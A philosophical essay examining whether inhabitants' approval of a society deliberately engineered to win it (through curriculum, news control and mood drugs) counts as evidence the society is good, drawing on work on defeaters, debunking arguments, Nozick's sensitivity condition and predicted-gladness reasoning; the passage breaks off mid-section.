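# Engineered approval as evidence that a future is good

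## Why approval looks like evidence, and how design threatens it

Engineered approval is people's approval of their society when someone has deliberately set out to make them approve. It raises a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and good reasons for belief. An outsider ordinarily has some reason to think a society is good if its inhabitants think so, but may have less reason, or none, if a designer arranged things so that they would. Philosophers have discussed closely related problems for decades, often when the belief in question is about morality or God.

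Suppose a planner founds a settlement far from any other society and wants its people to approve of it. She writes the school curriculum, chooses which outside news reaches them, and supplies drugs that keep them in good spirits. A generation later, nearly all the inhabitants think the matter over and sincerely say in a survey that their society is good. An outsider who knows only the survey result wants to know whether the society is good.

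The merits of a future are how good it is by a standard that doesn't depend on its inhabitants' approval. Approval is the inhabitants' considered judgment that their future is good, so a passing mood or a forced signature does not count. The planner is an approval-seeking designer, which is a person, institution or system that shapes a future to win approval, even if it also has other aims. Engineered approval is approval that such a designer deliberately produced or secured. The settlement may still be a good place, since the planner may also have built excellent hospitals and honest courts.

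### Why approval ordinarily counts

The inhabitants of a society know things about it that an outsider might take years to learn, such as how tired their work leaves them, whether their neighbours are trustworthy and what happens to people who quarrel with an official. People also tend to complain when conditions are bad. They sometimes get used to bad conditions instead, but wide approval is still more likely in a good society than in a bad one.

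The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the future is good, divided by its probability if the future is not good. If nine in ten good settlements would win wide approval, but only three in ten of the others would, the ratio is three, and approval is evidence that the settlement is good. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is one, and approval is not evidence either way.

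The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. James Hawthorne illustrates this with two experiments in *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first experiment's outcome is a thousand times more probable than the second's under either of two rival hypotheses, so the two outcomes are equally strong evidence for deciding between the hypotheses. Making approval more probable therefore doesn't weaken it as evidence unless the planner raises its probability by a larger factor in a bad settlement than in a good one. That is easy to imagine with her methods, since a good settlement would probably have won approval without the drugs.

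### Goodness that approval does not create

All of this assumes that approval does not itself make a future good. If it did, the planner would have made the future good by producing approval, and we would instead have to ask whether approval produced in her way is the kind that makes a future good.

Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that attacking a value judgment through its origins works only if there is some truth about value, independent of people's attitudes, that the judgment could miss. He discusses the claim that evolution gave people some of their moral convictions regardless of whether those convictions are true. On the view that value instead comes from people's deepest concerns, it makes little sense to worry whether those concerns came from a process that tracks the truth about value.

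The settlement example needs only the narrower assumption that the inhabitants' own approval does not determine how good the settlement is. The standard of merit might still depend on someone's attitudes, such as those of well-informed people elsewhere. Happiness can also be among the merits. If the drugs make people happier, the settlement may be better for that reason, but their judgment that it is good does not make it any better.

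### What would have happened otherwise

The suspicion about the planner is about a counterfactual: what the inhabitants would have judged had their settlement been worse. Philosophers analyze such claims using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis made standard around 1970, which ranks worlds by their similarity to the actual one. On this account, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds.

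Suppose that the settlement is good, and consider the claim that its inhabitants would still have approved if it had not been. The claim is true if they approve in the nearest world where the settlement is not good, meaning the possible situation that meets this condition and is most like the actual one. In that world the courts might be corrupt, while the planner, the curriculum and the drugs are the same. If the claim is true, epistemologists would say that the approval is not "sensitive" to the settlement's merits. They have a separate condition, "safety", which approval meets if the inhabitants could not easily have approved of a future that was not good.

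A claim about what would have happened can become false when a condition is added. A dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if the room had also lacked oxygen. Adding a condition means considering a different possible world, which may be much less like the actual one. Similarly, the inhabitants might have kept approving if the courts had been corrupt, but stopped if the harvest had also failed three years running. We therefore cannot infer what would have happened in much worse settlements from what would have happened in the nearest bad one.

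### Rebutting and undercutting

Epistemologists call new information that spoils a reason for belief a defeater and, following the American philosopher John Pollock, distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater removes the support the evidence gave, without showing the conclusion false. A visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on the assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may well be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

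For the outsider with the survey, a smuggled photograph of starving children would be a rebutting defeater, since it is evidence that the settlement is bad. News of the curriculum and the drugs is a candidate for an undercutting defeater. It bears on the connection between approval and merits. (It might do some rebutting too, if one thinks that people who run good societies seldom need to drug anyone, or that a drugged life is a worse one.)

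An example from Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, comes closer to the settlement, because the evidence in it also consists of people's answers. A pollster questions 1,000 Texas voters chosen at random, and 87 per cent of them say that they will vote Republican. The pollster concludes that roughly 87 per cent of Texans will do so. Then she comes to believe that the respondents decided their answers by flipping a coin. This gives her no reason to think that the true figure is something other than 87 per cent. It does take away her reason for thinking that it is 87. (A fair coin would practically never produce so lopsided a result in a thousand tosses, but the example works just as well with biased coins.)

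The settlement is harder to judge than the poll. The coins had no connection with how Texans meant to vote, but the planner's inhabitants formed their opinion while living in the settlement, and its merits may have influenced that opinion. The pollster can also go back and ask for honest answers, and Sturgeon notes that further sound polling might show her original conclusion was right. A second survey of the settlement would reach people with the same schooling, news and drugs, so the outsider would have to look for another kind of evidence.

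Pollock and his co-author Joseph Cruz held that an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt or deny that "you would not have the inductive evidence unless" the conclusion were true. This fits the poll, because after the news about the coins the pollster can no longer suppose that a different Texas would have given her different answers. Sturgeon thinks the account fails in other cases. He describes a woman who tastes milk to see whether it has gone off. She believes that she relies on taste alone, but without knowing it she relies on smell. Someone she trusts tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. On Pollock's account this should undercut her belief that the milk is fine, but Sturgeon argues that she may reasonably keep it. He concludes that a defeater undercuts a belief only in combination with a further belief about what the first one rests on.

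In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath (2021) agrees that Pollock's account faces problems with beliefs not inferred from anything, such as those that come straight from the senses. But he thinks the account is roughly right for beliefs inferred from other beliefs, where defeat requires no further belief about one's own mind. He thinks Sturgeon has found a separate kind of defeat, in which a person has reason to think their own belief is unreliably based.

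McGrath's division matters here because the outsider and the inhabitants reason from different evidence. The outsider infers from nearly everyone's approval that the place is probably good, and news of the planner's methods directly threatens that inference. An inhabitant usually judges the place by her own life there, rather than by the fact that she approves of it. If she hears about the drugs, she has to work out how much of her judgment came from them.

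A person can even be justified in a belief when her holding it gives others no evidence that it is true. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, imagine a girl, Gabby, in whom a random cosmic event plants the belief that ripe Gala apples are red. Nothing can strengthen or weaken this belief. Later she sees many such apples. They argue that her belief is then justified by what she sees, even though seeing the apples does nothing to sustain it. But someone who knew about the cosmic event and had only Gabby's word to go on would learn nothing about apples from her belief. An inhabitant of the settlement might likewise have excellent grounds for approving of it, while her approval is worthless as evidence to an outsider. The argument against engineered approval concerns its worth to the outsider.

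### The argument

In outline the argument is:

1. The designer aimed at the inhabitants' approval.
2. The inhabitants would have approved whatever the merits of their future.
3. What would have occurred whatever the merits is no evidence of the merits.
4. So this approval is no evidence of the merits.

Philosophers call arguments like this debunking arguments. In an example from Bourget and Mendelovici, Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Then he learns that Alice gives As to all her students. This doesn't show that Bob is a bad student, but it removes Carlos's reason for thinking he is a good one. Kahane gives a similar example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite. Kahane also quotes Derek Parfit on attitudes that evolution explains, such as caring less about pain once it is in the past.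 Parfit reasoned that everyone would have such an attitude even if it were not justified, so the fact that everyone has it "cannot be a reason for thinking it justified". This is nearly the same as the step from (2) and (3) to (4).

Political philosophy has a similar-looking rule, Bernard Williams's Critical Theory Principle. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) states it as the rule that coercive power ought not to create people's acceptance of its own justification. Williams was concerned with whether a state is legitimate, so the planner could violate his principle even if her settlement were a splendid place to live. That violation would not show that approval there is no evidence that the settlement is good, so someone could accept the principle and reject (4), or the reverse.

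Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can show that a belief is unjustified but cannot, by itself, show that it is false. So if the argument succeeds, the outsider should judge the settlement as she would have before seeing the survey, adjusting only for anything she learns directly from the planner's conduct.

Premise (1) is true of the settlement by stipulation. In other cases, historians or investigators would have to determine whether it is true. Premise (1) isn't needed to derive (4), which follows from (2) and (3) alone, but the designer's aim is a reason to believe (2).

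The fact that the planner sought approval is not obviously a sufficient reason to discount it. What causes a belief is sometimes also a good reason to hold it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That explanation doesn't undermine his belief. Similarly, if the planner sought approval by making the settlement pleasant and fair, then the inhabitants approve largely because it is pleasant and fair. Kahane adds that the full causal story behind any belief will include factors with no link to its truth. A belief's origin undermines it only if the truth could have played no part in producing it. So a defender of the survey can grant that the planner wanted approval, and that her drugs helped, and still deny that the inhabitants would have approved however bad the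 settlement was, even in a famine.

Philosophers dispute premise (3), though it looks like common sense. Explanationists think that a belief loses its justification when its explanation has no suitable connection with what the belief is about. Modalists look to what would or could easily have happened, as Parfit did. Bourget and Mendelovici reject both views. They hold that a justification fails if and only if the person learns that it is no more likely to obtain if the belief is true than if the belief is false (a likelihood ratio no greater than one). Information that falls short of this may weaken a justification but does not cancel it. McGrath likewise counts a reduction in support as a form of defeat. Design might therefore only weaken approval as evidence, or it might "screen off" approval from merits, so that the survey gives the outsider no further evidence once she knows about the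 design.

Whether (3) is true may depend on which of these views one applies to the phrase "would have occurred whatever the merits". Suppose the planner's methods would have secured approval in the nearest world where the settlement is not good, but would have failed in a third of the bad settlements she might have ended up with, weighted by probability. A modalist who looks only at the nearest world will conclude that the inhabitants would have approved anyway, so their approval is no evidence that the settlement is good. But if approval was nearly certain in a good settlement, it was more probable there than in a bad one, where its probability was two thirds, so the survey is still evidence by Bourget and Mendelovici's test.

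## The sensitivity test for approval

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made sensitivity part of his definition of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Becker and Black (2012), in *The resilience of sensitivity*, credit Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman with earlier versions of the idea. In the simplest version, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. A true belief therefore counts as knowledge only if her way of forming it lets her tell the actual situation from the one she would have been in had the belief been false.

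Melchior (2020) gives Nozick's full definition in *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*. For any statement p, a person knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. she believes that p;
3. if p were false, she would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, she would believe that p.

Philosophers now call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. Condition 4 adds to the first two because it also covers situations where p is still true but other things are slightly different.

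To approve of a future is to judge that it is good, so the definition applies to approval, with "our future is good" in place of p. Approval is sensitive if the inhabitants would not have approved had their future not been good. It has adherence if they would also have approved of other good futures much like their own. The planner's methods threaten sensitivity, though her drugs probably improve adherence, since without them some people in a good settlement would have withheld their approval after a gloomy winter.

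If the inhabitants' approval is insensitive to whether the settlement is good, so is the conclusion of an outsider who relies only on their approval. Had the settlement not been good, the inhabitants would still have approved, the survey would still have recorded their approval, and she would still have concluded that the settlement was good. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) explains that, strictly, the comparison has to hold fixed how people formed the belief, which here means how they came to approve.

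### Finding the nearest bad settlement

To apply the condition, the outsider has to work out what the settlement would have been like if it had not been good, which depends on why it is good. Suppose it is good largely because its courts are honest, and the courts are honest because of one stubborn chief judge. In the nearest world where the settlement is not good, someone else became chief judge and the judges take bribes. Few inhabitants go to court, the planner keeps the bribes out of the news, and the schools have taught everyone that people who lose cases deserve to lose. Nearly all the inhabitants would still have approved, so their approval is insensitive.

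Suppose instead that the courts are secure but the food supply is not, and that one dry spring would have brought hunger. The planner cannot hide hunger by controlling the news, and her drugs are too mild to make people overlook it. If the settlement had not been good, its inhabitants would have been hungry and would have said so in the survey. Their approval is therefore sensitive, although the planner, her methods and the actual survey result are the same as before. To establish that approval is insensitive, the outsider has to know both what the planner did and where the settlement was vulnerable.

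Insensitivity is also a weaker charge than premise (2) of the argument against engineered approval, which says that the inhabitants would have approved *whatever* the merits. If the future could most easily have gone wrong through bribery, and the inhabitants would still have approved in that case but not in a famine, then their approval is insensitive even though premise (2) is false.

### Worse conditions or a different standard

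"Had the settlement not been good" could describe two situations. In the first, the standard of goodness is unchanged but conditions in the settlement are worse, for example because the judges take bribes. In the second, the judges are as honest as they actually are, but the standard is different, so honest courts do not count in a society's favour.

The first reading is the natural one for judgments about particular things. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) argues that if George W. Bush's invasion of Iraq had not been wrong, it would have differed in some non-moral respect, perhaps by killing far fewer people. A world in which the same invasion, with the same deaths, was permissible because morality was different would be much less like ours, if such a world is possible at all. Similarly, the nearest world where the settlement is not good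 is one with worse courts or worse hospitals.

Sinclair (2018), in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, uses this point to defend ordinary moral judgments. He judges that it is wrong for Jones to torture someone, partly because the torture causes unwanted agony. If the act were not wrong, it would not cause such agony, and Sinclair would not judge it wrong. His judgment is therefore sensitive, even if evolution explains why humans make moral judgments at all.

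This defence works because Sinclair can find out whether Jones is causing agony. But the planner can prevent her inhabitants from finding out about the bribes, or she can let the news through and teach children that bribery is harmless, so that they don't mind. Teaching them this changes the inhabitants' standard, but not the standard that determines whether the settlement is good or bad. Even then, the outsider only needs to ask what the inhabitants would have thought if the judges had taken bribes.

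Evolutionary debunking arguments have more trouble, because they are also aimed at basic moral beliefs, which are general beliefs about which non-moral features make something right or wrong. The belief that causing pain is bad is an example. In 2001 Richard Joyce, one of the best-known debunkers, asked readers to imagine one world with real moral requirements and one without. He argued that natural selection would have disposed people to make moral judgments in both, which suggests that moral beliefs are insensitive.

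But debunkers typically grant that basic moral truths are necessary, so if it is a basic truth that causing pain is bad, it is bad in every possible world. On the standard account of counterfactuals, a conditional whose "if" clause describes something impossible is automatically true. The conditional "if causing pain had not been bad, people would not have believed that it was" is therefore true, however people came by the belief. Basic moral beliefs thus pass the sensitivity test trivially, and Joyce's argument fails against them.

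Sharon Street, another debunker, replies that the standard could have been different in a looser sense, because our concepts don't rule out any answer about what matters. Clarke-Doane objects that beliefs Street does not want to debunk would then fail the test too. For example, our concepts don't rule out the view, held by some metaphysicians, that particles arranged in the shape of a rock do not make up a further object, a rock. If that view were true, people would still believe in rocks. Joyce has become more cautious about such tests. According to a review of the essay collection *Explanation in Ethics and Mathematics*, he observes that sensitivity and safety are much more compelling for contingent facts, which could have been otherwise, than for necessary ones.

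The argument against engineered approval avoids this problem because it is a contingent fact that a particular settlement is good. The argument would avoid the problem even if the standard of goodness were also contingent, for instance because it depended on the attitudes of well-informed people elsewhere. The outsider could still ask about worse conditions, as long as a change of judges would be a smaller departure from the actual world than a change in those people's attitudes.

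The contingency also makes the outsider's task empirical. She has to find out how many inhabitants ever see a courtroom, which news reaches them and what the drugs do. By contrast, Baras (2020), in *No Need to Get Up from the Armchair*, argues that philosophers need only a superficial knowledge of science to assess the case against basic moral beliefs, at least if moral truths are objective and not facts about the natural world.

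### Joyce's pill

Joyce's best-known illustration comes from his 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality*, which Sinclair quotes. Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. A man who has always believed that Napoleon lost discovers that someone once slipped him the "lost" pill. Joyce thinks this discovery should put the man's belief on "the dubious list", though it does not show that Napoleon won. The pill stands for evolution, which Joyce thinks gave people their moral beliefs regardless of whether those beliefs were true.

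Clarke-Doane objects that the comparison with basic moral beliefs fails because the outcome of Waterloo was contingent. If Napoleon had won, the man would still have swallowed the pill and believed that Napoleon had lost. Nobody can say the same about a necessary truth without first making sense of its being false. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with the planner, because the merits of her settlement are also contingent, so the pill is a better model of her work than of evolution's.

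It isn't a perfect model, though. Joyce anticipated the complaint that his pill was too specific, since evolution did not give people each of their moral judgments ready-made. He described a second pill that makes a person form beliefs about Napoleon, while triggers in the person's surroundings determine at random what those beliefs are. Joyce thinks these beliefs are undermined as well. Sinclair adds that the triggers presumably don't involve Napoleon himself. Inhabitants of the settlement are in a different position, because the surroundings that influence their beliefs are the settlement itself. The drugs may incline them to think well of wherever they live, but a closed hospital or a dishonest official could still change their minds.

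It also matters why someone slipped the man the pill. If a history teacher did it, and would have chosen the other pill if Napoleon had won, then the man's belief is sensitive despite its strange origin. A planner could behave like the teacher and hand out the drugs only if the settlement was good. But a planner who wants approval either way would hand them out even if the settlement was bad, so people's approval would not be sensitive to whether it was good.

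### Learning that a process is insensitive

*Debunking Arguments from Insensitivity* (Braddock 2017) argues that if the process behind a judgment is insensitive, that defeats the judgment's justification, whether or not knowledge requires sensitivity. Braddock offers this argument as a replacement for Joyce's, which he reconstructs and raises difficulties for. If Braddock is right, a defender of the survey can't dismiss its insensitivity as harmless on the grounds that many epistemologists deny that knowledge requires sensitivity.

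In the general form Baras gives for such arguments, a person learns that the processes that produce certain of her beliefs are insensitive to the relevant truths, and so those beliefs are no longer justified. He includes the words "I learn that" because of cases like a stopped clock. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at 12:06 is justified in believing that it is 12:06, as long as she does not know that the clock has stopped and could not have known. Once she finds out, she loses that justification, even if by luck it really is 12:06. This doesn't require a theory of knowledge, because she only has to see that the hands would have been in the same place at another time.

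Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a similar case. Someone learns that he was bound to believe a flattering thing about himself because he tends to overrate himself. If the flattering thing is contingent, he now has reason to doubt that he would have believed otherwise had it been false, which seems to undermine his belief. (They use such cases to support a broader thesis, modal security, which also concerns safety.) If the planner's schools taught children to overrate their own society, anyone who learns this has the same reason to doubt their approval.

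Applied to the survey, the argument begins with an outsider who justifiably believes that the settlement is good. She then learns that the planner's methods would have produced the same approval even if the settlement had not been good. She can no longer rely on the survey, just as someone who discovers that the clock has stopped can no longer rely on it to tell the time.

### False beliefs that are justified

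White objects to such arguments because *every* false belief is insensitive. If a belief is false, the nearest world where it is false is the actual world, and the person holds the belief there. A rule that insensitive beliefs are never justified would therefore imply that false beliefs are never justified. But some false beliefs are justified. A juror may convict an innocent man because of forged documents that no expert could have detected. Her belief in his guilt is false, and so insensitive, but she has excellent reasons for it. Sinclair accepts the objection and concludes that sensitivity does not seem necessary for justification.

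Baras's clause about learning answers most of this. The juror does not know that her belief is insensitive, so the argument does not count against her. If someone later proves to her that the man is innocent, she will learn that her belief was insensitive, but she will give it up because the proof shows that it is false, which makes the proof a rebutting defeater. Clarke-Doane and Baras separate such cases from undercutting by asking whether new information gives a person reason to doubt that her belief *is sensitive if it is true*. News of the planner's methods can give an outsider that reason. The outsider can suppose that the settlement is good and still see that its inhabitants would have approved if it had not been.

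Baras notes that some philosophers would drop the clause, because they think only the belief's sensitivity matters, whatever the person knows about it. White's objection is harder for them to answer, but they could say that justification depends on the process that produced the belief, and that a process that usually tracks the facts can still go wrong, as the trial did.

With the clause, an outsider who doesn't know about the planner is justified in trusting the survey even if the approval is insensitive. Her justification is at risk only if she learns that the approval is insensitive.

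### The garbage chute

Sensitivity has a more serious problem with inductive reasoning, in which people infer things they have not observed from what usually happens. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, which Melchior (2021) discusses, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise building. Later, on the street, he believes that the bag is in the basement, and he seems to know it. But his belief is insensitive, because if the bag had not arrived, it would presumably have snagged on the way down, which hardly ever happens, and Ernie would still have believed that it was in the basement.

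Jonathan Vogel, who raised this problem before Sosa, has a similar example about golf. Sixty players are about to play a short but difficult hole, and a man is sure that they won't all get a hole-in-one. He would be just as sure if all sixty were going to get one.

If knowledge required sensitivity, Ernie would not know where his rubbish was, and people would know very little about anything they had not checked. Few philosophers accept these conclusions. According to Melchior, the most common response to this and other problems has been to replace sensitivity with safety.

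The clause about learning does not help here. Ernie can work out that he would have held the same belief if the bag had snagged, and reasonably remain as confident as before. So learning that a belief is insensitive does not always remove its justification. The general form that Baras describes therefore needs a further condition to distinguish Ernie's belief from one based on a stopped clock.

The difference between the chute and the stopped clock seems to lie in their likelihood ratios. Suppose that Ernie drops a bag down the chute on fifty evenings out of a hundred, that one of those bags snags, and that no one else uses the chute. A bag reaches the basement on forty-nine evenings, and Ernie dropped a bag on all of them. No bag arrives on the other fifty-one evenings, and he dropped a bag on just one of those. The probability that he dropped a bag is therefore 1 if a bag arrived and 1/51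 if none did, a ratio of 51. His dropping a bag is strong evidence that it arrived, even though he would still have dropped it if it had been going to snag. The stopped clock would have shown 12:06 whatever the time was, so the ratio for its reading is 1.

Engineered approval could resemble either case, depending on how many kinds of bad settlement the planner's methods would produce approval in. If the methods would produce it in nearly all of them, the survey is much more like the stopped clock. The sensitivity condition covers only the nearest bad settlement.

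A defender of the test could reply that Ernie has long experience of rubbish chutes, while the outsider may have no comparable record of planned settlements. If she knew that inspectors had found ninety-five of the last hundred settlements to be good, she could reasonably conclude that this one was probably good too, but she wouldn't need the survey to conclude that. The chute example shows that an insensitive belief can be well supported, but insensitive approval may still add nothing to that support.

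John Greco, in the volume that Becker and Black introduce, starts from the idea that one purpose of the concept of knowledge is to pick out good informants, which is what the outsider wants the inhabitants to be. He argues that good informants need to be right only in situations close to the actual one, whereas the sensitivity condition sometimes depends on what they would believe in very remote ones. On this view, if every bad version of the settlement is remote, it may not matter much that the inhabitants would have approved of those versions.

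### The slightly worse settlement

The sensitivity condition has the opposite problem when the nearest bad settlement is very similar to the good one. Imagine a second settlement that is good and has its inhabitants' approval, with no planner, honest schools, a free press and no drugs. If it had not been good, it might have fallen only slightly short, with one clinic fewer and court cases that took a few weeks longer. Nobody would have noticed the difference, and the inhabitants would still have approved. So their approval is insensitive too, though no one has manipulated them.

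This can happen even if the settlement is excellent. The nearest world where it is not good will often be one where it has lost just enough of its merits to stop being good, since losing more would be a bigger change. There are exceptions, such as a settlement that would be good unless a war broke out. If insensitivity stopped approval from being evidence, honest approval would often not be evidence either, and outsiders could hardly ever learn anything from asking people about their society.

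One reply is to draw a weaker conclusion from approval. A bathroom scale accurate to within a kilogram cannot show whether someone who weighs 70.2 kilograms is above or below 70, but it can show that she is above 60. Similarly, honest approval may be insensitive to whether the settlement is good but still sensitive to whether it is tolerable.

Suppose, to simplify, that we can score a settlement's merits from 0 to 100, that 60 or more is good, and that both settlements score 70. Honest inhabitants approve of any settlement that scores at least 55, while the planner's inhabitants approve of any that scores at least 20. The table lists three conclusions an outsider might draw and shows which inhabitants would still have approved if each conclusion had been false by one point.

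| Conclusion | Score if it were just false | Would honest inhabitants still approve? | Would the planner's inhabitants still approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settlement scores at least 60 | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| The settlement scores at least 50 | 49 | No | Yes |
| The settlement scores at least 15 | 14 | No | No |

Neither group's approval is sensitive to whether the settlement is good. Honest approval is sensitive to whether the settlement scores at least 50, but approval from the planner's inhabitants is not, because she has lowered the point at which approval would stop from 55 to 20. Their approval is still sensitive to whether the settlement scores at least 15, so an outsider who hears of it can rule out the very worst conditions.

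This reply keeps Nozick's condition but applies it to a different statement. The drawback is that whether approval is sensitive now depends on which conclusion the outsider wants to draw. Some philosophers have instead replaced the counterfactual with probabilities. Either way, the outsider needs to find out how much worse the planner could have made the settlement before its inhabitants stopped approving. If the drugs are strong enough to keep them approving at a score of 0, their approval is not sensitive to any conclusion about the settlement's merits, even a modest one.

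## Approval that follows whichever future is chosen

A planner can also predict, before she builds a settlement, that its inhabitants will approve of it, and offer this prediction as a reason to go ahead. But if her methods work well enough, she could make the same prediction about a quite different settlement.

### Being glad afterwards

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a familiar way of making decisions. One evening she has to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She expects that if she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, so she concludes that she should work. This looks like sound reasoning. By being "glad" she did something, she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, not being in a particular mood.

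The same reasoning goes wrong in other cases. A fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a child. She knows she would love the child and would be glad to have had him. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they refuse it, deafness will help shape his friendships, interests and character. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish he had turned out utterly different, so they will be glad they refused. Harman thinks neither the girl nor the parents should act on these predictions.

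She sets aside some easier cases. Suppose a drug would lead her to make choices that seriously harmed her, while keeping her happy with them and glad she took it. That gladness would be unreasonable, so predicting it gives her no reason to take the drug. If the planner relies on mood-lifting drugs, her inhabitants' gladness may be unreasonable too. But the young mother is neither drugged nor deceived, and it is reasonable for her to be glad that the child she loves exists.

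To explain why the reasoning is tempting, Harman formulates a principle that she calls Reflection for Desires. A person should prefer now that something be true if she reasonably believes that:

1. she will reasonably prefer it in the future; and
2. she won't be in a worse position then to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

Someone who follows this principle treats her future self as an expert on what to want. Harman rejects it because of cases like that of the fourteen-year-old who has decided to conceive. The girl meets both conditions, yet she should still prefer to wait. She will come to love her child, and that love will make her later preference reasonable, but she doesn't have it yet. As a mother, she may even agree that waiting would have been better and still reasonably not wish she had waited.

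The deafness case is more controversial because Harman assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. But the case is a counterexample to the principle as long as Stevie's parents are not obliged to prefer leaving him deaf.

### Two incompatible conclusions

If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, and she will be glad she waited. She can therefore argue that she should conceive now, because she will be glad if she does, and that she should not, because she will be glad if she doesn't. At least one conclusion is false. Harman observes that this contradiction proves the reasoning sometimes fails but doesn't explain why.

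Weakening the conclusions to say that either choice would be reasonable makes them compatible, but that doesn't help. Harman thinks conceiving now would still be unreasonable, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either, because the worse choice can produce the stronger gladness. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary has the child, she will find the thought of the child not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence.

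The problem also arises when people judge a change in a person by asking that person afterwards. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, considers technology that could reshape people's experience by controlling their brain activity. He argues that letting the later self decide would make almost any intervention look successful, because the person's contentment is part of the outcome and not "an independent audit of it". He also rejects giving the earlier self an absolute veto, because people sometimes seek such changes deliberately. A similar difficulty affects laws that aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, conclude that this criterion is indeterminate for certain decisions.

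Harman doesn't give up on predicted gladness altogether. In the paper-writing case, working really is the better option, and that fact explains both why she should work and why she will be glad. Her gladness is therefore a sign that she should work, though it isn't what makes working right. She thinks this is typical, so a prediction of gladness is normally a good reason that further facts can defeat. Her partial list of defeaters is that the gladness would:

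- be unreasonable;
- result from misleading evidence;
- arise from love for someone;
- arise from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last two could apply even in a settlement with honest schools and no drugs. People who grow up there will marry and have children there, and develop characters they don't want to exchange. They can reasonably be glad that someone built the settlement, even if a better one was possible.

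### Deciding for other people

The planner, though, is choosing for other people, as parents do. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks whether the prediction "you'll be glad I did it" can show that treating someone in a certain way is morally permissible. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had described parents' authority as a kind of wager that their children will later see its wisdom. A child who hates piano lessons may one day be grateful for them.

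Howard tests the idea with a supposedly true story from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown of the Fratellini family said on French television that when he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs to make him walk comically. Howard imagines the father reasoning that he loves being a clown and that his son will love it too and someday be glad. The prediction comes true, but she thinks it obviously didn't justify breaking the boy's legs.

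John Rawls drew a sweeping conclusion from a similar case, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment that makes her abandon a philosophical belief and later endorse the treatment. He held that her endorsement doesn't help to justify the treatment. Howard thinks Rawls reached this conclusion too quickly, because every value has causes, many of them other people's choices, and the patient may have acquired her own reasons to be glad she was treated.

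She proposes predicting the person's attitude in every relevant future and asking whether each attitude would be reasonable. In the simplest case, he would reasonably be glad of one choice and would reasonably regret the alternative, so the first choice is justified. Harman's evening fits this pattern if she would regret going to the film.

The clown's case does not fit, because the son would be glad either way. Howard asks how each attitude would form. Following Jon Elster, she calls a preference adaptive if someone has unconsciously adjusted it to the few options left to him. Broken legs would remove many of the boy's options, so the father can't tell whether his son's gladness would be more than a way of coping. He has no such doubt about the gladness his son would feel with sound legs. Howard concludes that leaving the legs alone is permissible, and that the son's predicted gladness can't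 justify breaking them.

She thinks the comparison is inconclusive in Stevie's case. He would reasonably be glad with or without the implant, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. Just knowing that the child would be glad in both futures doesn't help in either case. The clown's father gets an answer only because he has a reason to distrust one of the two attitudes.

Howard and Harman disagree on several points. Howard doesn't accept that being deaf is worse than hearing, so she thinks Stevie's parents might be right to refuse the implant, though not for the reason they give. Harman lists attachment as a defeater, but Howard thinks gladness that comes from attachment can count, as long as one compares the alternatives. Howard also denies that a prediction about a single option is, by itself, even a defeasible reason to choose it. For example, if the alternative to working on the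 paper is an evening with an old friend, Harman would be glad either way, though neither evening would change whom she loves or who she is.

Howard seems to be right about choosing between options, since the prediction that Harman will be glad if she works doesn't show that working is better than seeing her friend. But if she would probably not be glad of a wasted evening, her predicted gladness is still some evidence that working wouldn't waste it.

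They also differ about regret. Harman leaves open whether people should always choose an action if they would reasonably be glad they took it and reasonably regret not taking it. She worries that there may be reasonable aversions, which could make someone regret the better option. In a later paper, *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Howard describes patients with recurrent lymphoma who had high-dose chemotherapy and a stem cell transplant. Beforehand they often saw death as the only alternative, but afterwards a significant number said they wouldn't consent to the treatment again. Howard argues that predicting regret can make someone confront how a choice may change her values, and doesn't necessarily show that she is about to make a mistake.

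### Borrowing a belief from the future

Harman's objection to Reflection for Desires doesn't automatically apply to predicted approval, because approval is a belief, whereas being glad is a preference. Beliefs, as she points out, aim at the truth whenever people hold them, so it might be reasonable to defer to a well-informed future belief even though it isn't always reasonable to defer to a future preference.

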